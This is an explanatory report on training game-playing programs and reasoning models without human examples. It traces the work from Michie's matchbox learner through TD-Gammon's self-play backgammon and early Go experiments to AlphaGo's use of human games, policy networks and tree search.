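# Training game players and reasoning models without human data, from TD-Gammon to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

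## What counts as human data in training

In this report, human data means records of what people did or wrote, such as game records, replays, worked solutions and web text. Developers can train a program on these records to play a game or solve a mathematical problem, or they can let it make attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Many well-known systems combine the two methods. Since the early 1990s, developers have repeatedly built a strong system on human examples and then asked whether it would do better without them. They have done this in backgammon, Go and chess, and more recently with language models that reason in text.

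The game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show every part of the question.

### Learning from examples and learning from results

A developer could collect the records of ten thousand games of noughts and crosses between people and pair each position with the move the player chose. The developer then feeds the positions into a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually changes the weights so that the network gives the recorded moves higher probability. Training a network to reproduce given answers is called supervised learning, and when the answers are human actions, it is called imitation. The trained network gives a probability for each empty square in any position, and these probabilities are its policy. The training doesn't depend on who won, so a network trained on bad games will play badly.

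Reinforcement learning (RL) works without the recorded answers. The learner tries moves and receives a number called the reward, and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) contrasts this with supervised learning, which needs a teacher signal that gives the correct output for every input. A reinforcement learner gets only a score for what it did, often at the end of a long sequence of moves, and has to work out which moves deserve credit or blame.

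The British researcher Donald Michie built a reinforcement learner for noughts and crosses out of matchboxes and beads. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can meet. Each box holds coloured beads, with each colour standing for a square. The operator shakes and tilts the box, and the first bead to reach the front decides the move. After a defeat, the operator removes the deciding bead from every box used in the game. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of the same colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

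The first box starts with four beads for each of three openings (corner, side and centre), so each opening has a probability of 4/12, or 33%. One win raises the chosen opening's probability to 7/15, or 47%, while one defeat lowers it to 3/11, or 27%. Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, down to a single bead per move on the seventh turn, where one defeat removes the move for good. Michie wanted this because the last moves before a defeat are the most likely to have caused it.

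The beads are a policy. Other learners keep a value as well: an estimate of the final result from a given position. For noughts and crosses a table will do. The developer enters 1 for positions the learner has won, 0 for those it has lost or drawn, and 0.5 for everything else. After each move the program shifts the earlier position's number a little towards the later one's:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

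With α set to 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads directly to a win rises to 0.55. In later games the value of the position before it rises too, so the effect of the result spreads backwards from the end of the game towards the opening. The learner then prefers moves that lead to high-value positions. In chess or Go, a learner sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so a network replaces the table and estimates values for positions that haven't come up before.

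Michie's matchboxes played against a person. Michie also had a computer simulate the machine and play both sides, at about a game a second. Both sides learned, and they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. Training a system on games it plays against itself or its earlier versions is called self-play. Developers call the training *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate, if a network starts self-play from random weights with no human examples.

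A player can also look ahead before moving, which is called tree search. In noughts and crosses, the search can run to the end of every game. The board can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can go through them all, assume the best play by each side and work back to the right move. In chess, Tesauro gives 30 to 40 legal moves as typical for a position, and at 35 moves a turn, two turns by each player already make about 1.5 million continuations. A chess search therefore has to skip some moves and stop early. The policy selects which moves to search, and the value estimates the result of the game from the positions where the search stops.

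### Where people enter a training run

Recorded moves are only one way for people to influence what a system learns. There are at least seven:

1. Example actions. These are the recorded moves in the ten thousand games, which the learner copies.
2. Hand-made input features. A developer can give the network more than the contents of nine squares, for instance a count of the lines where one side needs only one more mark. Michie did something similar when he treated rotations and reflections of a position as the same position. In one case this cut seven available moves to four.
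3. The rules, or a simulator that applies them. Michie's boxes held beads for empty squares only, so the machine never had to discover that it could not play on an occupied one. Tree search leans on the rules even more, since the program must compute the position after each imagined move.
4. The reward. Somebody decides what counts as success, and how much. Michie first gave a draw a fixed bonus. He later revised the computer program to compare each result with the average of past results, so that a draw counts as a success for a learner that usually loses and as a failure for one that usually wins.
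5. The choice of problems. A trainer can start every game from the empty board or pick out difficult positions. In mathematics, somebody usually writes the questions.
6. The opponents or partners. Michie himself played against the machine in its first tournament. He varied his replies to its opening, and this decided which boxes got practice.
7. Pretraining text. Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the web, and at that stage they call it a base model. Such text includes explanations of noughts and crosses, so a base model's first game is far from random play.

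In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish rewards that measure the consequences of an action from rewards that record a human judge's opinion of it beforehand. In noughts and crosses, scoring the finished game gives the first kind of reward, and having an expert mark each move gives the second. People can be involved in both. A diner who says a cake tasted good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is judging it in advance. Silver and Sutton accept that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes its dealings with people.

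When developers say a system was trained without human data, they usually mean that they left out examples of people doing the task, such as recorded games or worked solutions. Michie's matchboxes would qualify because they contained no recorded games, although people supplied the rules, the symmetries, the rewards and the opponent. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games and few hand-made features, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* specifies that it kept the rules, the board's grid and its symmetries. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, skipped the stage of training on worked solutions but started from a model pretrained on human text.

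In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argues that the phrase *tabula rasa* is wrong for such systems. He describes cognition as a function of four things, f(a, r, k, e): built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge, and experience. A real blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to zero, with little more than a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Tree search alone breaks that condition, since programmers write it and the system does not learn it. Marcus considers DeepMind's earlier Atari player closer to a blank slate because it received the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no search. He assumes that this system could not have mastered Go unaltered, and infers that built-in structure accounts for part of the later success. The inference is reasonable, but he had no experiment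 to support it.

Marcus is right about the wording, but his objection leaves open the narrower question of whether the human games themselves helped or hurt. Developers can answer that with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed. For noughts and crosses, they would train two copies of the same network with the same rules and rewards, and show the ten thousand human games to only one. If they also change the network or the search, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the human games.

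### What imitation might cost and what it might save

There are two opposed expectations about how such an experiment will turn out. One is that the human games hold the learner back. Silver and colleagues warn that expert data may limit the performance of systems that learn from it. Tesauro had earlier made the more concrete point that experts are often wrong, and often share the same errors. He writes that backgammon and Othello players had come to reject many beliefs that experts of the previous 20 years held almost unanimously. A program that copied those experts would have copied their errors. Silver and Sutton extend the argument to reasoning in general by imagining an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem by spirits, and further imitation would not correct it. They see the same limit in rewards that depend on a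 judge's opinion, because the learner gets no credit for a strategy that the judge undervalues.

Imitation can produce a player better than any one of its teachers by averaging out their separate mistakes. Suppose that in some position of noughts and crosses most people find the right move four times out of five, and their errors are scattered over the other squares. A network that imitates them well will give the right move a probability of about 0.8. If it picks moves at random according to its probabilities, it will err about as often as its teachers. If it always plays its most probable move, it will always be right in that position. Imitation can't average out a mistake that most of the teachers share, and Tesauro's discarded beliefs were mistakes of this kind.

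The other expectation is that a learner without examples may never get started, because reinforcement learning needs some success to reinforce. In noughts and crosses, random play produces plenty of wins; in Michie's simulation the opening player had an advantage of about 2 to 1. But in a task with 20 steps and ten options at each step, where the reward comes only if every choice is right, random behaviour succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice the learner will never receive a reward. If human examples raise the chance of the right choice to 90% at each step, the learner succeeds in about one attempt in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), which is often enough for it to keep improving by trial and error.

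Playing against an expert can speed up learning even when the learner doesn't copy the expert's moves. Michie called learning against a random opponent "enormously more difficult and time-consuming" than learning against an expert, because an expert's replies confine the game to a small part of the tree. In his two simulated runs where the opening player learned against random play, it never became infallible, although he blamed that mainly on rewards and penalties that were too strong. However, a learner that has faced only expert replies has had little practice with the positions that follow an opponent's blunder.

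Noughts and crosses is too simple to settle whether human data limits a system or helps it get started. People can play it perfectly, so training on their games need not limit the system, and random play sometimes wins, so the system can find rewards without human examples. In a harder domain, the answer should depend on how far the best human performance falls short of the best possible, and on how often an untrained system earns any reward. Both vary by task, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for Go and for conversation.

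### Capability, legibility and human-likeness

Removing human examples can change more than how well a system performs, so three measures are needed.

Capability is how well the system does the task. In two-player games the usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts a score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point. In the common form of the system, player A's expected score against player B is

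E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A stands 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5 and E comes to 0.76, so A should take about 76 points from 100 games. Silver and colleagues equate the same gap with a 75% chance of winning.

An Elo rating has meaning only within the group of players that produced it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will draw every game against each other and end up with equal ratings, even if one is much better at exploiting beginners. A program that gains 500 points against its own earlier versions has shown that it beats those versions, which is weaker evidence of skill than a match against outsiders. For mathematics and programming, researchers mostly measure the share of problems a system solves, using a fixed check such as a matching answer, a passed test or an accepted proof. When such a check also determines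 the reward during training, that reward is called a verifiable reward.

Legibility is how well people can understand why a system acts as it does from its actions, text or internals. Anyone can look into a box in Michie's machine and count the beads to find the probability of each move, but they still have to work out for themselves why a corner is a good opening. Game-playing networks are harder to inspect because they have a great many weights instead of a few beads, and their moves come without explanations. Evidence about the legibility of these moves therefore comes largely from strong players who try to explain them or learn from them.

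Language models write reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates this text from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether the person who asked the question could follow it without outside help. To score well, the text must be in the language of the question. A separate scale, for coverage, measures whether the text contains all the steps the reader needs to reach the same answer. The paper applies both scales only to problems that the model solved correctly. A chain of thought can score high on legibility even if it is confused or has little to do with the final answer, so a high score doesn't prove that the text shows how the model reached that answer.

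*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instead combines measures of length, repetition and backtracking with a practical test, in which a weaker model is given part of the reasoning and must continue it. The two approaches can give different results. A very terse solution does well on length but may do badly on coverage, so a finding that training made a model "less legible" means little without knowing which measure the researchers used.

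Human-likeness is how closely a system's behaviour, mistakes included, matches what people would do. The simplest test takes positions from human games and counts how often the network gives its highest probability to the move the person played. Silver and colleagues use this count. It can overstate how human-like a system is, because many positions leave little choice. When an opponent at noughts and crosses has two marks in a row and an open third square, a perfect player and a careful child will both block. Their moves differ in the positions where the child makes a mistake.

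*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of chess, tested predictions separately for players of different ratings. The researchers limited the chess program Stockfish to 15 different search depths, which made it weaker to different degrees. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, even the shallow versions, which should have predicted weak players best if a shallow search resembled weak human play. Leela, a chess program built on a neural network, matched human moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish did, but each version of Leela predicted players of all skill levels about equally well. A developer therefore can't make a program that plays like a beginner just by weakening a strong engine.

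## TD-Gammon and self-taught backgammon, 1989 to 1995

Michie's machine needed a separate box for every position, so the method could not work for larger games. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel described a checkers (draughts) program that scored positions by adding up weighted terms, and adjusted the weights while playing against a second version of itself. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it could play better than Samuel. But the program chose its 16 terms from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and he found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own.

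Gerald Tesauro took up the problem again in backgammon, first with expert examples and then without them.

### Neurogammon and the expert's choices

In backgammon, two players move 15 pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, according to the roll of two dice. The first to take every piece off the board wins. A player who lands on a single opposing piece hits it and sends it back to the start, while two or more pieces on a point block the opponent. A win before the opponent has taken off any piece is called a gammon and counts double. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred continuations per turn. This makes deep search impractical, so a program has to judge positions well.

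In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on 3,202 positions. Tesauro, a strong player, had scored some of the legal moves in each position from −100 to +100. The best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program, but only 41% without a set of hand-made input features. Examples taken from ordinary play repeated the common principles and hardly covered the rare ones, so the researchers had to design some positions themselves. At the time, they considered learning from the results of games much less efficient than learning from a teacher, partly because a teacher supplies more and better information.

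This work led to Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and used a few features that encoded expert concepts. It won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London. Tesauro (1989) wrote in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that no learning program had won a tournament before.

### Learning from the next prediction

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then tried to do without the expert. He used temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method that updated the value table for noughts and crosses, but with a network in place of the table. The later estimate is often the better one because the program has by then seen another roll of the dice. In self-play the method works like this:

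1. The network reads a position and outputs P, its estimate of the probability that White will win.
2. The program rolls the dice, lists the legal moves and lets the network score the position after each. It plays the move with the highest P for White, or the lowest for Black.
3. It compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier estimates closer to the new one.
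4. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate: 1 if White has won, 0 if Black has.

Sutton's version of the method, TD(λ), changes the weights after move t by

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w P_k

Here w denotes the network's weights and Δw_t the change in them. P_t and P_{t+1} are the estimates for position t and the next position. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇_w P_k gives, for each weight, how fast the estimate for position k rises as that weight increases. The sum runs over all positions so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction applies to the older ones. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

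Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.50 in the third position of a game and 0.60 one move later, a difference of 0.10. If the gradients for one weight at the first three positions were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, their discounted sum is 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.368. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.368, or about 0.0037. The program makes similarly small changes to thousands of weights after every move.

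Setting λ to 0 corrects only the most recent estimate, as in the table for noughts and crosses. When λ = 1, the corrections over a whole game add up to training every position on the final result.

### Expert examples against self-play

Tesauro trained two sets of networks with the same design. Each network had 198 inputs, which recorded the number of pieces at each location and whose turn it was, with no expert features. Each also had up to 40 hidden units, which compute intermediate quantities between the inputs and the output. The expert-trained networks learned from more than 15,000 positions to score the expert's move above every other legal move. The self-play networks started with random weights and at first won about 1% of games against Gammontool. Those with 0 or 10 hidden units trained for about 50,000 games, and the 20-unit network trained for 100,000. The 40-unit network trained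 for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, compared with 59.4% for the best expert-trained network. Tesauro estimated that human beginners would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. When the two networks played each other over 10,000 games, the self-play network won 55%. It also tied with Neurogammon, which had the advantage of hand-made features.

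On a test of 500 positions, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often than the self-play networks did, but they won fewer games. The self-play networks tended to run and get into tactical fights, while the expert-trained ones tended to block, as human experts did. Blocking often led to complicated positions that the expert-trained networks could not evaluate properly. Tesauro saw this as a general weakness of imitation, in which a learner can copy an expert's way into a situation without having the skill to get out of it.

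The self-play networks trained on far more positions than the expert-trained ones, since 200,000 games at 50 to 60 moves each contain over 10 million positions, against 15,000 from the expert. Tesauro therefore showed that self-play could beat as many expert examples as he had been able to collect, but not that a self-play position teaches more than an expert one. The match results also leave out the final race, after the two sides have passed each other. Gammontool played it for both sides because the expert-trained networks had no training in it and the self-play networks played it poorly. In separate experiments on simplified endgames, self-play matched expert training at taking pieces off the board but was slightly worse in longer races, where the test again measured agreement with Tesauro's own choices.

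Self-play had nevertheless produced features of the kind Samuel had to supply by hand. When Tesauro examined the weights of the best network, he could interpret one hidden unit as measuring Black's lead in the race and another as measuring Black's attacking chances.

### Putting the expert features back

Tesauro next gave the self-play networks Neurogammon's features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that a piece will be hit. In a shorter conference paper, also called *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he reports that the best of these networks won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. The improvement can't all be credited to the features, since this network also had twice as many hidden units (80) and trained for over 300,000 games. The network lost to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by 13 games to 18.

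Networks with these features became TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors. Tesauro gives their results against leading players in points, which count gammons and doubled stakes:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (late 1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
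| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon finished seven points down in 1992, although IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* puts the score at 19 games each. These samples are small for a game with so much luck, so the experts' analysis of its moves is useful additional evidence. Robertie judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top-ranked players, wrote that its positional judgment was "far better than mine", though he still claimed an edge in some technical endings.

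The best TD-Gammon therefore used some human knowledge. It learned from no human games, but people had designed some of its inputs. Version 2.0 also had more training and a shallow (two-ply) search. For decisions about doubling the stakes, Tesauro fed the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. The version that used only the raw board was a strong intermediate player, about as good as Neurogammon.

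### Why self-play worked in backgammon

TD-Gammon learned by playing itself, even though it started with random moves and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. Tesauro credited three features of backgammon. First, the dice push the two sides into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may repeat a narrow set of moves and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Second, the dice and the rule that pieces move only forwards unless hit help to bring every game to an end. A random chess or Go program could repeat positions forever unless the rules forbade it. Third, a small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, each position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and moving one pawn can change the result.

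The network did not need very accurate estimates to choose good moves. Its estimates were often off by about 10%, while the best and second-best moves often differ by 1% or less. But the positions a player can reach with one roll are similar, so the network's errors on them tend to be similar too and cancel when it compares moves.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD-Gammon's success owed more to the game of backgammon than to TD learning. To test this, they used a much cruder method, starting with a champion network that had 20 hidden units and all its weights at zero. In each round, they added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights were moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. To reduce the effect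 of luck, the pair replayed each game with the same dice and the order of play reversed. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best player won 45%.

Pollack and Blair think backgammon suits self-play because the outcome of a game stays uncertain for so long. They had their final network play itself, then estimated the chance of winning from positions along the way. While the two sides could still hit each other, this chance mostly stayed between about 15% and 85%, so nearly every move could still affect the result. In many other games, an early blunder decides the outcome, and the learner gains nothing from the remaining moves. They also found that training against a fixed opponent, whether weak or strong, worked less well than having the champion play itself, which keeps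 the opponent at a suitable level. And since backgammon has no draws, two copies can't settle into drawing with each other.

Tesauro disputed the comparison in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998). He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and the one with 20 hidden units won nearly 56% of games while the one with 40 won 60%. By his conversion, the gap between Pollack and Blair's 40–45% and 56% corresponds to 400 to 550 rating points, about the distance from an average player to a world-class one.

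Tesauro suspected that the cruder method had learned only a linear evaluation, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position. Good backgammon requires more than that, because a feature's value can depend on the position. Holding the point just outside one's home area, for example, is useful early on but becomes a liability once the other pieces are home. Pubeval is itself linear, so a network that had learned such exceptions should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his network won at most 41% of games against Pubeval, and its weights stayed so small that the hidden units could only have produced a nearly linear result.

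Tesauro is right that the two methods did not reach similar levels. But much of Pollack and Blair's argument still holds, because even random changes to the weights produced a competent player through self-play. Backgammon seems to make the first stage of learning easy, and TD learning then reached a much higher level of play than random changes did. Neither experiment could show how well either method would work in a game without dice.

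### An early attempt at Go

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), tried the method on a small 9×9 board. Go has no dice, so their program chose moves partly at random, favoring those it rated higher. A plain network with 40 hidden units needed 659,000 games of self-play to play slightly better than Wally, a weak public-domain program.

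The researchers then built facts about Go into the network, for example that swapping the colours of all the stones reverses the evaluation, and that a local pattern usually means the same thing anywhere on the board. They also trained the network to predict who would end up with each point, which gave it far more information per game than learning only who won. This network surpassed Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, over 200 times fewer than the earlier network needed.

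Training against skilled opponents also helped. A network trained against Wally soon overtook the self-play version, but after about 2,000 games it had adapted to Wally's style of play and began to do worse against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. The researchers then trained it against that program, and after 1,000 more games the network could reliably beat The Many Faces of Go set to a low playing level. They were also starting to collect human games from an internet server. Self-play with a plain network worked in Go, but so slowly that the researchers turned to built-in structure, other programs and human records.

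### The slot and the split

TD-Gammon also has a reputation for changing how experts play, as Go and chess programs later did. Tesauro's main example concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. With the 1, a player can "slot" by moving a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. The piece is exposed there, but if the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can add a second piece to make a valuable block. A less risky option is to "split" the two pieces at the far end of the board by moving one of them a single step. In 1995 Tesauro wrote that almost all experts had slotted for 30 years, until Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in 1992 that favoured the split. After some tournament successes, Tesauro reported, the split had almost entirely replaced the slot.

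Woolsey (1995) gave a more modest account in *Opening Rolls*, published in the same month as Tesauro's article, when he answered a reader whom the article had surprised. He agreed that programs had given players new insights, but he credited Expert Backgammon and Jellyfish as well as TD-Gammon. He rated the split clearly better than the slot for 4-1 and a little better for 5-1. For 2-1, he called the two about equal and said they were still the most common plays.

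Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, writes that the split had been the accepted play with 2-1 for at least 150 years before a new generation of players made slotting fashionable in the 1970s. He confirms that by the end of that decade one could sit through a tournament without seeing a split, and that TD-Gammon and then Jellyfish brought it back. The Gammon Press also dates the change to the 1990s, but credits Jellyfish and Snowie and leaves TD-Gammon out.

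Later programs also overturned part of the advice. Slotting leads more often to back games, in which a player who has fallen behind holds points in the opponent's home area and waits for a late hit. The early programs played these badly. The analysis that favoured the split was a rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times and compares the results. A program that plays back games badly will undervalue the slot in its rollouts. Woolsey had warned of this in 1995, and Robertie reports that the slot gained value as programs improved. By 2006 the slot was the better play for 2-1, while the split remained clearly right for 4-1 and slightly ahead for 5-1.

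TD-Gammon helped revive an old move for these three openings, and later programs also chose it for two of the rolls. The programs' output did not include reasons for the moves, so experts had to work them out. Robertie's explanation is that the 4 in a roll of 4-1 already brings a piece to the 9 point, where 30 of the 36 possible rolls will make a good block on the next turn. There is therefore little reason to risk a piece on the 5 point.

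## AlphaGo and its start from human games, 2016

Twenty years after Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried self-play on a small Go board, programs still could not beat professionals on a full-size board. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) put the best programs of 2015 at about 6 dan, a strong amateur rank. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo began by copying human moves and then improved by self-play, combining the two methods Tesauro had compared in backgammon.

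### Why Go was hard for programs

In Go, two players take turns placing a black or white stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them and score by surrounding empty points. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* give about 250 legal moves per position. At that rate, there are about 3.9 billion possible sequences of two turns by each player, compared with about 1.5 million in chess.

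Go was hard for computers both because it has so many possible moves and because no program could judge its positions as well as TD-Gammon judged backgammon positions. Backgammon also has several hundred continuations per turn, but TD-Gammon's judgment was good enough that it needed hardly any search. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, contrasts Go with chess and shogi (Japanese chess). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, added up weighted terms such as the value of each piece and the protection of the king, and people set its 8,150 parameters by hand. The shogi program Bonanza learned 50 million weights from 50,000 professional games, but its developer, Kunihito Hoki, still chose what the terms described. In Go, all the stones are alike, and the worth of each depends on others across the whole board. Igami writes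 that even professionals could not explain what made a position good in words that a programmer could turn into code.

From 2006, programs avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times and counts the wins. It simulates more games from the moves that have done best so far. The method suits Go because each move adds a stone and the final position has a clear winner. Go programs rose from well below amateur dan level to 6 dan this way, but random moves are a poor guide to how two good players would finish a game.

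### Copying human moves

DeepMind started with 160,000 games played online on the KGS Go Server. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) gives the players' ranks as 6 to 9 dan, which includes strong amateurs as well as professionals. The games contained about 29 million positions, and DeepMind kept one million for testing, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). For each position, a policy network assigned a probability to every point on the board. Three weeks of supervised learning raised the probabilities of the moves the human players had chosen.

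On the test positions, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. The best result from other research groups was 44.4%, according to the lecture slides *AlphaGo* (McAllester, 2017). The network's inputs included hand-made features, such as the number of stones a move would capture. With only the stones and the recent moves as input, accuracy fell only slightly, to 55.7%. Tesauro and Sejnowski's backgammon network had depended far more on its hand-made features. The two results are hard to compare, though, because Tesauro and Sejnowski measured games won rather than moves matched, and McAllester notes that small improvements in predicting moves greatly increase the chance of winning.

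DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy on human games. It matched only 24% of human moves but took 2 microseconds to choose one, while the main network took 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo could therefore use it to choose moves, instead of choosing them at random, when it played a position out to the end of the game.

### Improving the policy by self-play

DeepMind next made a copy of the main policy network and trained it by self-play. After a game, the training changed the network's weights *w* by

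Δw = α Σ_t z ∇_w log P(a_t | s_t)

Here P(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the network assigned to its move a_t in position s_t, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. As before, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all the network's moves in the game. A win makes all those moves more probable, including the bad ones, and a defeat makes them all less probable. Michie's matchboxes worked in much the same way, using beads. According to the lecture notes, such a crude rule succeeded because the policy had started from human games and already played well.

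In each round, the network played 128 games against an earlier version of itself. Wu and colleagues explain that the training program picked this opponent at random from a pool and added the current version to the pool every 500 rounds. Varying the opponents made it harder for the network to specialise against one of them, as Schraudolph and colleagues' network had done against Wally.

After a day of training and 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the one trained on human games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that used Monte Carlo tree search. An earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% against Pachi. Igami compares this stage to giving the top human players long careers to gain more experience.

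### A value network that memorised human games

AlphaGo still needed a way to evaluate positions. DeepMind first trained a value network on the human games to predict the winner from any position. The network overfitted, so it was much less accurate on new games than on those in its training data. Kong's *AlphaGo*, lecture slides from the University of Hong Kong, gives the network's error as 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

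Successive positions in a game differ by a single move but share the same result. Kong counts 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, or about 184 positions for each result. The network could therefore reduce its training error by matching a position to its game and outputting that game's result, a failure that *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes as memorising full games.

DeepMind then generated 30 million games with the self-play policy and took one position from each, so recognising a game no longer helped the network predict its outcome. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), this reduced the overfitting.

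The number of separate games explains the failure, regardless of who played them, so the experiment does not show whether 30 million human games would have worked as well as self-play games. Taking one position from each human game would have given DeepMind only 160,000 examples. Nobody could have hired strong players for 30 million more games, but a program can play that many in a short time.

### Why the weaker policy worked better in the search

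During a match, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations before each move. Each simulation had four steps:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches the edge of the part of the tree it has already explored.
2. It adds a new position to the tree, and the human-trained policy gives each legal move there a probability.
3. It evaluates the new position with the value network and also plays one quick game to the end with the simpler policy. It then averages the two results.
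4. It uses this average to update the record of every move that led to the position.

At the end, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often. The score that guides the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through move a, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The second term is therefore a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. Plaat gives the constant c as 5, a high value that favours exploration. McAllester's slides and the lecture notes give a simpler version without the square root, but the square root is what eventually makes the search try unlikely moves.

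The probabilities P(a) could have come from either policy. The self-play policy was a much stronger player, but AlphaGo did better with the human-trained one. In their 2016 *Nature* paper, the developers suggested that this was because humans choose from a wide range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the stronger policy to concentrate on the single best move.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose move A is best, but the self-play policy gives it a probability of 0.5% and gives move B 97%. The human-trained policy also gives B the highest probability, but it gives A 15%. Without search, both policies would usually play B. In a search, A's bonus is 30 times as large with the human-trained policy, so the program will search A much sooner and can find that it is better. Plaat still finds the result surprising and thinks it needs more study.

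The finding gives limited support for using human data, because DeepMind had trained the self-play policy to win games without search, not to suggest moves for a search to examine. A policy trained through self-play to suggest such moves might have done better than both that policy and the one trained on human games.

### Lee Sedol and move 37

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. A stronger version then played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016 and won four games to one. Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, puts the audience at more than 200 million people.

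AlphaGo played the best-known move of the match, move 37 of the second game. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one to press on it from above. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying, according to a programming book published by Manning. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human player would choose the move. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that no experienced human player would ever have played it.

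The scoring rule shows how a program that had learned from human games could choose such a move. Suppose AlphaGo has run 10,000 simulations and all the moves look about even, with Q close to 0. The favourite has a probability of 0.4, and the search has tried it 5,000 times, so its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.04. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05, so the search tries it next. If the result is good, Q for that move rises and the search returns to it. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to make up for its low probability.

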